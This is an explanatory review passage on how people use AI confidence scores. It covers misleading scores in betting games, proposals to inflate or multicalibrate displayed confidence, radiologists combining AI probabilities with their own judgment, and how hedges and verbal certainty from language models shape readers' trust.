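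The control group of 39 people saw only ordinary questions. Two other groups saw ten ordinary questions, then five with misleading scores, then 45 more ordinary ones. For one group of 30 people, the misleading questions were confident errors, meaning wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%. For the other group of 40, they were unconfident correct answers, with scores between 10% and 40%.

Average bets were seven cents in the control group and five cents in the group that saw confident errors (p < .0001). Unconfident correct answers also lowered bets, but by less. Both kinds of misleading score reduced earnings by similar amounts. After the fifteenth question, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 cents in the group that saw unconfident correct answers and 4.0 cents in the group that saw confident errors. With groups this small, a difference of 0.2 cents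 is weak evidence that confident errors harm decisions more.

Confidence alone may not explain the difference in bets. After 15 questions, the AI had been right about 47% of the time in the group that saw confident errors and about 80% of the time in the group that saw unconfident correct answers. Observed accuracy strongly affected switching in the speed-dating experiments, so the first group may have bet less partly because it had seen the AI make more mistakes. A group that saw five wrong answers with low scores would have shown how much of the effect came from the errors themselves.

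### What recovered and what did not

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. Earnings in the table cover the period from about the nineteenth question onward.

| Confident errors | People | Earnings per question | Average bet after question 40 | Right about the AI after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 5.3¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 27 | 4.8¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 39 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
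| 5 | 30 | 4.0¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 30 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 30 | 2.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets, but three or more lowered them significantly. More than five did not lower them further. After question 40, the group that had seen five errors was almost as good as the control group at judging when the AI was right. A fixed cut-off at 45% would have been correct about 91% of the time, so both groups were close to the best possible result. But the group with five errors still bet 1.5 cents less than the control group, with no sign of recovery since the first part of the session.

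A rough calculation shows how much this caution reduced winnings. If bet size is unrelated to whether the judgment is right, average winnings are the average bet multiplied by the difference between the chances of winning and losing. For the last 20 questions, this gives 5.7 cents per question for the control group and 4.2 cents for the group with five errors. About four fifths of the shortfall comes from smaller bets and the rest from poorer judgments. For the group with nine errors, poorer judgments account for slightly more than half of the shortfall.

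Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants were betting on their own judgment of whether the AI was right. A large bet against an answer marked 25% shows trust in the score and distrust of the answer. Bets also depend on people's attitude to risk. Gains and losses were equal, so anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong would have expected to win the most by betting all ten cents, but even the control group bet less than seven.

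The caution spread to other kinds of question. Two further groups of 31 people answered a mixture of trivia and math questions, and confident errors appeared in only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the loss of trust carried over to questions where the scores had never been misleading.

The ECE did not reflect any of this. It was 0.28 in the group with five confident errors and 0.29 in the control group, because five unusual questions out of 60 hardly affect an average.

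### Constant and temporary distortions

Li and Steyvers found steady learning, while Dhuliawala and colleagues emphasize lasting damage. Both gave feedback after every answer, so the frequency of feedback can't explain the difference. The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants also became good at judging the AI, and only their willingness to bet on it stayed low. Li and Steyvers did not measure anything like willingness to bet.

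The distortions also differed. Li and Steyvers kept theirs the same for all 50 trials, so every result was evidence about the same rule, and participants could correct for the distortion with a new cut-off or by reading the scores in reverse. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' study, the AI's confident errors had scores that had previously indicated a right answer. Even after the ordinary scores returned, participants could not have used a cut-off to detect another such error. Betting less was too cautious in hindsight, but it was understandable because the AI had changed without warning and participants could not know that the errors were over.

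The stakes may have added to this caution. Dot participants gained a cent for a correct judgment and lost nothing for a wrong one, while participants in the betting game could lose ten cents on a single confident error. Neither experiment varied the stakes, so their effect is uncertain. The betting game took about seven minutes on average and the dot task took a median of nine, so neither can show whether lost trust returns after a day or whether people remember a learned correction that long.

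Feedback matters more when comparing these results with those of studies where people had none. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this directly, though without confidence scores. In one experiment, students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer on the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On a fifth question, which the students had confidently answered correctly, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

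Among students who learned the correct answer after each of four conversations, 67% then gave in to a chatbot that had always been right and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary life is often late, ambiguous or missing, especially when people ask an AI about things they don't already know. People would then have little chance to learn the corrections that Li and Steyvers observed.

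## Confidence scores adjusted to the person who reads them

In the dot experiments, people had to work out what a score meant. A designer could instead start from how people respond to scores and display the ones that lead to the best decisions. One proposal raises the scores because people give AI advice too little weight. Another keeps the scores calibrated but makes them depend on how sure the person already is. An experiment with radiologists tests whether people underweight an AI's advice, and whether this is their only mistake.

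### Raising the scores

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) argues for raising scores. It considers a person who follows the AI only when its confidence exceeds their own by ten points. If this person is 70% sure of one answer and the AI is 75% sure of the other, they keep their own answer and lose five points of accuracy. If the AI displayed 81% instead, they would switch to the better answer.

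Vodrahalli and colleagues collected responses from 246 people in the US to fit the adjustment to real behavior. Each task had 32 two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment or a person's income. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a scale, saw the advice as a marker on the same scale, and could then change their response. The "AI" advice was the average response of an earlier group of people, which tends to show lower confidence on harder questions. Participants read that the advice was about 80% accurate and got no feedback.

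The fitting had three steps:

1. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change their response, and another to predict the new response. The inputs included the first response, the advice and details such as age and education.
2. They passed the AI's scores through an adjustable formula before giving them to the two networks.
3. They searched for the settings that brought the predicted final responses closest to the correct answers.

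If $A$ is the log-odds of the original score, the formula displays a score with log-odds of

$$\text{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)$$

The sign keeps the AI's answer the same. The number $\alpha$ scales the scores, and $\beta$ moves them all away from 50%. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the scores don't change. With both set to 1, a score of 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The fitted $\beta$ was large, so even the least certain advice looked fairly confident.

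Everyone sees the same adjusted scores, however sure they are of their own answer, and this can reduce accuracy. Suppose the person who wants a ten-point margin is again 70% sure, but the AI is only 60% sure of the other answer. With both settings at 1, the display shows just over 80%, so they switch and lose ten points of accuracy. The same display would help someone who was 55% sure. Whether the adjustment improves accuracy overall depends on how often each case occurs.

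### Where the gains came from

Vodrahalli and colleagues then tested the adjustment on 200 new participants in the US, 50 for each task, who saw either the original or the raised scores. Accuracy rose more with the raised scores on nearly all the tasks. They also tested the same adjustment on 100 people in the UK, where it added 8.5 points of accuracy on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = .009).

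The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. The advice was right on 90% of the paintings and 87.5% of the cities, compared with 64% and 71% for people alone in the first round of data. On the other two tasks, the advice was right 78% of the time and people were right 70% to 73% of the time. As with the hotel reviews in the lie-detection experiments, much of the gain probably came from people following a far more accurate AI more often. In the first city experiment, where the AI was only about five points more accurate than people alone, inflated scores lowered accuracy.

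Another experiment with 100 people and the painting task tested whether variation in the scores mattered. Two of its four groups each saw a single confidence score for every painting, equivalent to 75% for one group and about 98% for the other.

| Scores displayed | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
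| Raised by the formula | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always 75% | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always about 98% | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The adjusted gain averages the results over 21 levels of first response, to allow for differences between the groups. It gives rare responses as much weight as common ones, which makes it much larger than the raw change. By either measure, people who saw a constant score gained at least as much as those who saw the original scores. Groups of about 25 people are too small to establish small differences, but there is no sign that varying the score from case to case helped. A constant score gives much the same information as an overall accuracy figure. All four groups would have done better by always following the AI.

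It is also unclear how well calibrated the raised scores were for the paintings. Vodrahalli and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 7.4 points for the original scores, but only for all four tasks combined. Averaging many people's responses often produces scores that are too cautious, and the advice on paintings was correct more often than the 80% stated to participants. If the original scores for paintings were too low, raising them would have corrected part of the error.

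### Calibrated scores that hide the best decision

The second proposal starts from a mathematical result in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez consider a person who decides between "yes" and "no" using their own confidence and the AI's. Both figures express the chance that the right answer is "yes", so an AI that is 80% confident in "no" shows 20%. The person sensibly follows a monotone rule, meaning that if they would say "yes" at some pair of figures, they would also say "yes" if either figure were higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that in some situations no monotone rule makes the best decisions, even when the AI's scores are perfectly calibrated.

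Their proof includes a small example. Suppose a doctor has low, medium or high confidence that a patient has a disease, and an AI shows 50%, 60% or 90% confidence. Six combinations occur, all equally often. The table gives the true chance of disease in each.

| Doctor's confidence | AI shows 50% | AI shows 60% | AI shows 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | – | – |
| Medium | 30% | 90% | – |
| High | 90% | 30% | 90% |

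The AI is perfectly calibrated. Of the patients marked 60%, for example, half have a 90% chance of disease and half a 30% chance, which averages 60%. The doctor's confidence is also a reasonable guide, since the chance of disease rises from 30% to 60% to 70% across its three levels. But when the AI shows 60%, the doctor should diagnose the disease at medium confidence and not at high confidence. This might happen if the same harmless old scar raised both the AI's score and the doctor's confidence.

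A doctor who knew the whole table would be right 80% of the time, compared with 73% for a doctor following the best monotone rule. Under that rule, the doctor says "yes" at every combination where the disease is likely, but also at the combination of high confidence and 60%, where it is not likely. Few doctors would discover the more accurate rule, because it requires them to reverse a diagnosis as they become more confident in it.

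Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's remedy is a condition they call human-alignment. If $h$ is the person's confidence and $b$ the AI's, then for any two combinations with $h \le h'$ and $b \le b'$,

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{yes} \mid h', b') + \alpha$$

When both figures go up, the true chance of "yes" must not fall by more than $\alpha$. The full definition also lets the designer set aside a small share of cases. If $\alpha$ is 0, some monotone rule is optimal. Otherwise, when the goal is to be right as often as possible, the best monotone rule loses at most $2.5\alpha$ in accuracy. This guarantee is loose. In the example, the largest fall is 60 points, which gives a limit of 150 points, but the actual loss is under seven.

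### Calibrating within each level of human confidence

Ordinary calibration averages over everyone who sees a score. *Multicalibration*, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness, also requires the scores to be calibrated within each of several groups of cases. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define the groups by the person's own confidence and prove that this ensures alignment.

One way to adjust the scores is to group past cases by how confident the person was, then divide each group into equal-sized bins by the AI's score. The system replaces the score in each bin with the share of cases in that bin where the answer was "yes". In the example, a doctor with medium confidence would now see 90% where the AI used to show 60%, and a doctor with high confidence would see 30%. The AI would show only 30% or 90%, and a doctor who said "yes" at 90% would be right 80% of the time.

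Unlike the scores raised by Vodrahalli and colleagues, these remain calibrated. But the system has to ask for the person's confidence before it can show a score. If the multicalibration is perfect, the score already accounts for everything the person's stated confidence reveals, so they do best to follow it. They can improve on it only if they know something that their stated confidence doesn't convey. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* points out that noise in people's confidence reports can affect alignment. A system that depends on those reports could then show the wrong score.

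To see whether misalignment occurs in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalyzed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The scores were almost perfectly aligned on the cities task and least aligned on the income task. The cities task was also the only one where people's final responses separated the two possible outcomes better than the AI's scores did. However, the tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise treating this comparison with caution.

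### A card game with misleading samples

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) varied alignment within a single task. Participants guessed the color of a card drawn at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They saw 21 of the cards, gave a guess and their confidence in it, saw the AI's estimate of the chance of red, and could then revise both answers. The game then revealed the card, and participants won or lost a point worth £0.12 in each of the 24 rounds.

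The AI's scores were calibrated by design, but among piles with the same score, some had more red cards than the score indicated and some had fewer. To create misalignment, the program showed one group too few red cards when the pile had more than the score indicated, and too many when it had fewer. Among piles with the same score, these participants therefore tended to be more confident in red when red was less likely. A second group saw samples distorted in the opposite direction, and a third saw fair samples. A fourth group saw the same kind of samples as the first, but with multicalibrated scores.

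| Group | People | Largest alignment error | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 102 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| Misaligned samples, multicalibrated scores | 100 | 0.12 | 3.3 |
| Samples distorted the other way | 100 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| Fair samples | 99 | 0.06 | 5.5 |

These 401 people were part of a sample of 703, and the other 302 supplied the data for the multicalibration. The analysis left out 61 of the 401 because they gave unusual answers in check rounds.

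Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted a guess as correct if it named the more common color in the pile. When their first guess was wrong, participants in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the right color at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group. The confidence scores shown to the two better-aligned groups had a higher expected calibration error, so choosing a display by this measure would have favored the least useful one.

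Alignment may not account for all of the 15 points, because the groups saw different cards. Sometimes a pile was mostly red but the sample suggested black. In the misaligned group, this happened mainly when the AI's score was too low, so the score pointed only weakly to red or even pointed to black. In the group with the opposite distortion, it happened mainly when the score was too high, so the score pointed strongly to red. Participants in that group therefore got the strongest help when the sample was misleading. Comparing only rounds with a wrong first guess does not remove this difference.

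Multicalibration provides a cleaner test because both groups saw the same kind of samples and only the scores differed. It raised the rate of correct final guesses by about two percentage points, both when the first guess was right and when it was wrong. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong, with odds of only 2.59 to 1 in favor. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer bins or more data to produce a larger effect, since their adjustment removed less than half of the largest alignment error.

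The theorem explains little of the difference between groups. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also calculated how accurate the best monotone rule would have been in each group, and the results were almost the same. Participants in the misaligned group could have used a sensible rule and done nearly as well as the others, but they didn't find one. No group saw the AI's guesses without scores, or with only an overall accuracy figure, so the game can't show whether people needed case-level scores.

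### Radiologists and a probability for each finding

Both proposals are based on studies of people doing unfamiliar tasks for small sums. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated as a working paper in July 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on cases from 324 past patients with chest X-rays. For each patient, radiologists estimated the probability of each possible finding, such as an opaque area in the lungs, and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

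The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probability for each finding, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not use clinical histories. During their training for the experiment, all participants read about the AI's accuracy compared with that of radiologists and saw its output for 50 example patients. Some radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI, in most cases at least two weeks apart.

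Many of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but they became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average error in their probabilities by 4%.

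The average combines opposite effects. AI probabilities close to zero improved the radiologists' estimates, while those in the middle of the range made both their estimates and their treatment decisions worse. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. More evidence could not, on average, make a person less accurate if they combined it correctly.

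### Underweighting and double counting

To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{final log-odds} = b \times \text{evidence from the AI} + d \times \text{own log-odds}$$

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its score is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who weighs everything correctly has $b = d = 1$. In the best-fitting model, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. This supports the premise of Vodrahalli and colleagues.

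But underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. They call this mistake signal dependence neglect.

For example, suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 10% chance that the finding is present. The AI then shows 40% because of the same shadow. If the radiologist has already taken account of everything the AI used, the estimate should stay at 10%. But 40% is well above 15%, so the radiologist treats it as new evidence for the finding and, with the fitted weights, raises the estimate to about 17%.

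The data show the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although using the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the model, and the version that ignored the overlap clearly fitted the data best. They did not preregister this comparison, and other explanations may fit as well. The harm from uncertain scores does not depend on this model.

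Raising the scores would therefore correct only one of the two mistakes. If the display moved scores away from 50% as in the earlier example, with both settings at 1, the AI's 40% would appear as 20%. The radiologist's estimate would then rise to only 14%, so the adjustment would help. But a score of 60% that also added nothing new would appear as 80% and raise the estimate to 25% instead of 20%. Multicalibration is closer to what is needed, because it measures what the AI's score adds to a given level of human confidence. Agarwal and colleagues tested neither adjustment. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. All their AI conditions displayed probabilities, so the experiment can't show the effect of displaying only an accuracy figure.

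### Objections to inflated scores

A display that shows 80% when the chance is 60% is misleading, and Vodrahalli and colleagues agree. They write that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use and that they aimed to show why designers should take human behavior into account. They partly defend the approach by suggesting that people may not grasp what a confidence of 70% implies, and that a higher number could nudge them to absorb it. This is reasonable if the user's only task is to choose between two answers. But a doctor may also use the number to decide whether to order another test or what to tell the patient, and an inflated figure is wrong for those purposes.

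The adjustment may also work only for the people it was derived from. The UK results are some evidence against this, though they come from the same kind of online participants on two of the same tasks. Radiologists varied in how much weight they gave the AI, and 48% improved with its help. A single formula would lead some of them to give it too much weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues reply that an accurate model of each person would let the display correct their biases, sometimes by lowering the scores. They acknowledge that nobody can model individuals perfectly, and that they did not test experts or tasks where people are usually more accurate than the AI.

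Users may also learn what the scores mean. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's behavior stays the same, gave their participants no feedback that might have changed it, and left the effects of learning to future research. People in the dot experiment did get feedback, and they learned to discount overconfident scores within 50 trials. If users shown raised scores did the same, the benefit would disappear, and raising the scores again would only restart the process. Users who found out that the inflation was deliberate might also distrust the AI's answers, as people seem to have done in the second city experiment.

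Confidence displays can also be used to teach. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practiced making probability judgments with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. The researchers displayed the same AI's confidence in three different ways. They conclude that the display best calibrated to the AI is not necessarily the best for teaching people to judge probabilities themselves. Designers may therefore need to show different scores depending on whether they want users to make the best decision now or to manage without the AI later.

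## Language model answers with confidence expressed in words

The radiologists and the card players saw a probability beside each of the AI's judgments. People who ask a large language model a question usually see an answer in fluent prose, without a probability or an accuracy figure for that kind of question. They have to infer how likely the answer is to be right from its wording, detail and length.

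### What the model's probabilities indicate and what readers believe

A language model computes probabilities as it writes, and researchers can often read them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with what readers believed. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4o mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o, gave short answers to trivia questions.

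For the exam questions, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D and rescaled them to sum to 1. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". They then chose 350 exam questions for each model and 336 trivia questions, spread fairly evenly over levels of model confidence.

In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answers and ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues define two gaps between the readers' estimates and the model's probabilities. The *calibration gap* is the difference in expected calibration error (ECE). The *discrimination gap* is the difference in AUC, which measures how well the estimates or probabilities separate right answers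 from wrong ones.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE (points)** | | | |
| Model's probabilities | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, wording matched to probabilities | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **AUC** | | | |
| Model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to probabilities | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

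With ordinary explanations, readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The discrimination gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.19 across the three models. The calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, but only 2 for GPT-4o mini, whose own probabilities were somewhat too low.

Readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because spreading them evenly over confidence levels brought in many hard ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions that readers saw, compared with 85% of the 5,000 from which the researchers drew them. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated how well it did on the chosen questions. But PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and its readers had the largest calibration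 error.

No group saw an accuracy figure for the chosen questions, which might have corrected the general level of readers' estimates. No group saw the model's probabilities either, so the experiment can't show whether giving readers them would have worked better than words.

### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that expressed different degrees of certainty. Each opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The 179 new participants saw each phrase with questions at every level of model confidence, so the phrases did not indicate how confident the model was.

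Readers' estimates rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", and with the length of the explanation. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The extra text did not help readers find the mistakes. Readers' AUC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data fit the hypothesis of no difference about four times better than the alternative. Both AUCs are slightly lower than in the first experiment, perhaps because readers gave weight to phrases that meant nothing.

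Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested, why models write convincing explanations for doubtful answers. One is that developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

### Wording that follows the model's probabilities

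Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its probabilities, by keeping only the ratings where the phrase already fit the probability. For GPT-3.5, the fitting phrase was "not sure" when the model's probability was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was above 65% but no more than 75%, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

Among these ratings, the discrimination gap was smaller by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM 2 and half for GPT-4o mini. The calibration gap fell to 5 points for GPT-3.5 and 7 for PaLM 2. People reading GPT-4o mini's answers became better calibrated than the model's own probabilities.

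These figures are probably too favorable, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the improvement was a little over half that in the table, with GPT-3.5's readers having an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 20 points. That average includes cut-offs that no designer would choose, so realistic figures may lie between the averages and those in the table.

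Length could also have contributed, since two thirds of the explanations in the second experiment were short or missing, and readers trust short answers less. But length was probably not the main cause, because a further experiment with 81 people used the same kind of selection and gave similar results (an AUC of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2). In that experiment, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, with no instruction to shorten them.

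Nobody in these experiments used a system whose expressions of confidence were reliable throughout. Users of such a system might learn to give those expressions more weight, particularly if they found out which answers were right.

### Better estimates without better answers

On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answer after reading the model's. Matching the wording to the probabilities helped them better judge when the model was likely to be wrong, but it did not make their answers more accurate.

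The participants knew too little to use the warning. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. On the questions where they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Choosing at random among the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so the participants had some relevant knowledge. A warning is less useful with four possible answers than with two, because rejecting one still leaves three to choose from. To benefit, the participants would have needed another source, such as an expert or a search engine.

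### Random hedges in a medical search engine

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) let people use other sources while answering eight yes-or-no medical questions. They recruited crowdworkers in September 2023 and analyzed responses from 404 of them. Most saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and they were right on four of the eight questions.

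One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and from a general perspective for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The program hedged answers at random, so the hedges were uninformative. A fourth group had no AI. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

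| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. General hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the evidence that first-person wording works better is weak. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, general hedges lowered agreement by more (14 points against 6). First-person hedges made people significantly less willing to use the system in future.

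Random hedges improved accuracy in this study, whereas random confidence scores were harmful in the first section's worked example. The AI in that example was more accurate than the person. In this study, the AI was right half the time, while people without it were right on about three quarters of the questions, mostly by searching the internet. Only about a fifth of participants' answers relied on a search when they had the AI's unhedged answers, compared with 93% without the AI, so anything that made them doubt the AI was likely to help.

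The hedges also prompted people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported using an internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. This suggests that a reminder to check can help even if it carries no information about the case, which may also partly explain why the changing display helped the pilots in the icing experiment.

An exploratory analysis gives some idea of how far the result would extend to a better AI.

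| Participants' accuracy | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| General group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

First-person hedges lowered people's accuracy by three points when the AI was right and raised it by about eight when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a different AI, first-person hedges placed at random would stop helping once that AI was right about 74% of the time, and general hedges placed at random would stop helping at about 57%. These thresholds are rough because the estimates are uncertain and the answers covered only eight questions. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers would help however accurate the AI was.

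The comparison within groups also misses part of the effect. Even when the model's answer was unhedged, people in the first-person group answered correctly about 74% of the time, ten percentage points more than the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

Kim and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, caution against generalizing from a single experiment. Microsoft's design guidance now includes first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I am 60% confident that...". Microsoft also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with actual users. Kim and colleagues did not test any phrase containing a number or show any group an accuracy figure.

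### How much doubt a phrase conveys

A designer who wants to match words to probabilities has to know how people respond to each phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured these responses for many expressions in a simulated trivia task.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
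| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then come from only four people, but the difference between "not sure" and "sure" is far too large to be due to chance.

The lowest rates show how a hedge can lead readers to reject good advice. If a model is right on 60% of the answers it introduces with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", readers who reject nearly all of them will miss many right answers, as people did with low-confidence advice in the logic puzzles. But the response to a phrase also depends on what comes with it. Kim and colleagues' participants still agreed with more than 70% of the answers that began with a similar hedge but had no "maybe" and included an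 explanation and linked sources.

### A certainty percentage beside the evidence

A language model's interface can also show confidence as a number. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to imagine they were publishing fact-checks. Participants read eight claims, each with a "true" or "false" verdict from the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the model's certainty as a percentage. They could open two documents on which the model had based its verdict, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

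The model was right on half of the claims, and its certainty was above 50% for half of its right verdicts and half of its wrong ones, so the certainty level did not indicate whether a verdict was right. Participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, F(1, 207) = 55.55, p < .001. Their behavior, and not only their confidence, therefore changed with the certainty level.

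The percentage may not have caused all of this difference. Each claim had one fixed level of certainty, so the experiment compared four claims with four different ones, which is the same weakness as in the logic-puzzle experiment. Conflicting documents can lower a model's certainty, and a participant who read such documents might have wanted more research regardless of the percentage. Participants said they used the certainty score in 31% of their decisions and the documents in 68%.

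The scores were also hard to interpret. Warren and colleagues calculated certainty from the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, so the percentage was not the chance that the verdict was right. One screen showed the verdict "false" with 31% certainty, which would mean the claim was more likely true than false if a reader took the percentage as that chance.

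Two of the three groups also received written explanations, one group for the verdict and the other for the model's certainty. Neither kind of explanation had a detectable effect on how often people used the verdicts. The difference in use between high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts was 21 points with the percentage alone, 16 with explanations of the verdict and 12 with explanations of the certainty, but these three figures did not differ reliably from one another.

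Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The certainty level could not have helped them tell the two apart, so the documents probably did. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on a linked source for only about a third of the answers. Sun (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment, adds that people followed the AI less often and were more confident in their decisions when they used the documents. Every group saw a certainty percentage and none saw an accuracy figure, so the experiment can't show what either would add to the documents.

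### Stated confidence and internal signals

Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to express uncertainty. If a model's own statements of confidence were well calibrated, developers could simply show them. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examines why they may not be well calibrated.

In the paper, researchers prompted a model for answers without asking about its confidence. While the model processes each question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict from these numbers how often the model would answer the question correctly over repeated attempts. They found that the activations contained well-calibrated information about accuracy.

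The confidence a model states in words also corresponds to a pattern in the activations, but this pattern is almost unrelated to the one for accuracy. A model's activations can therefore contain good information about its chance of being right even when its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. The researchers could raise or lower the stated confidence by adding numbers to the activations, a technique called steering. An adaptive version of steering improved calibration. Steering requires access to a model's internal workings, so ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't use it to correct the chatbot's stated confidence.

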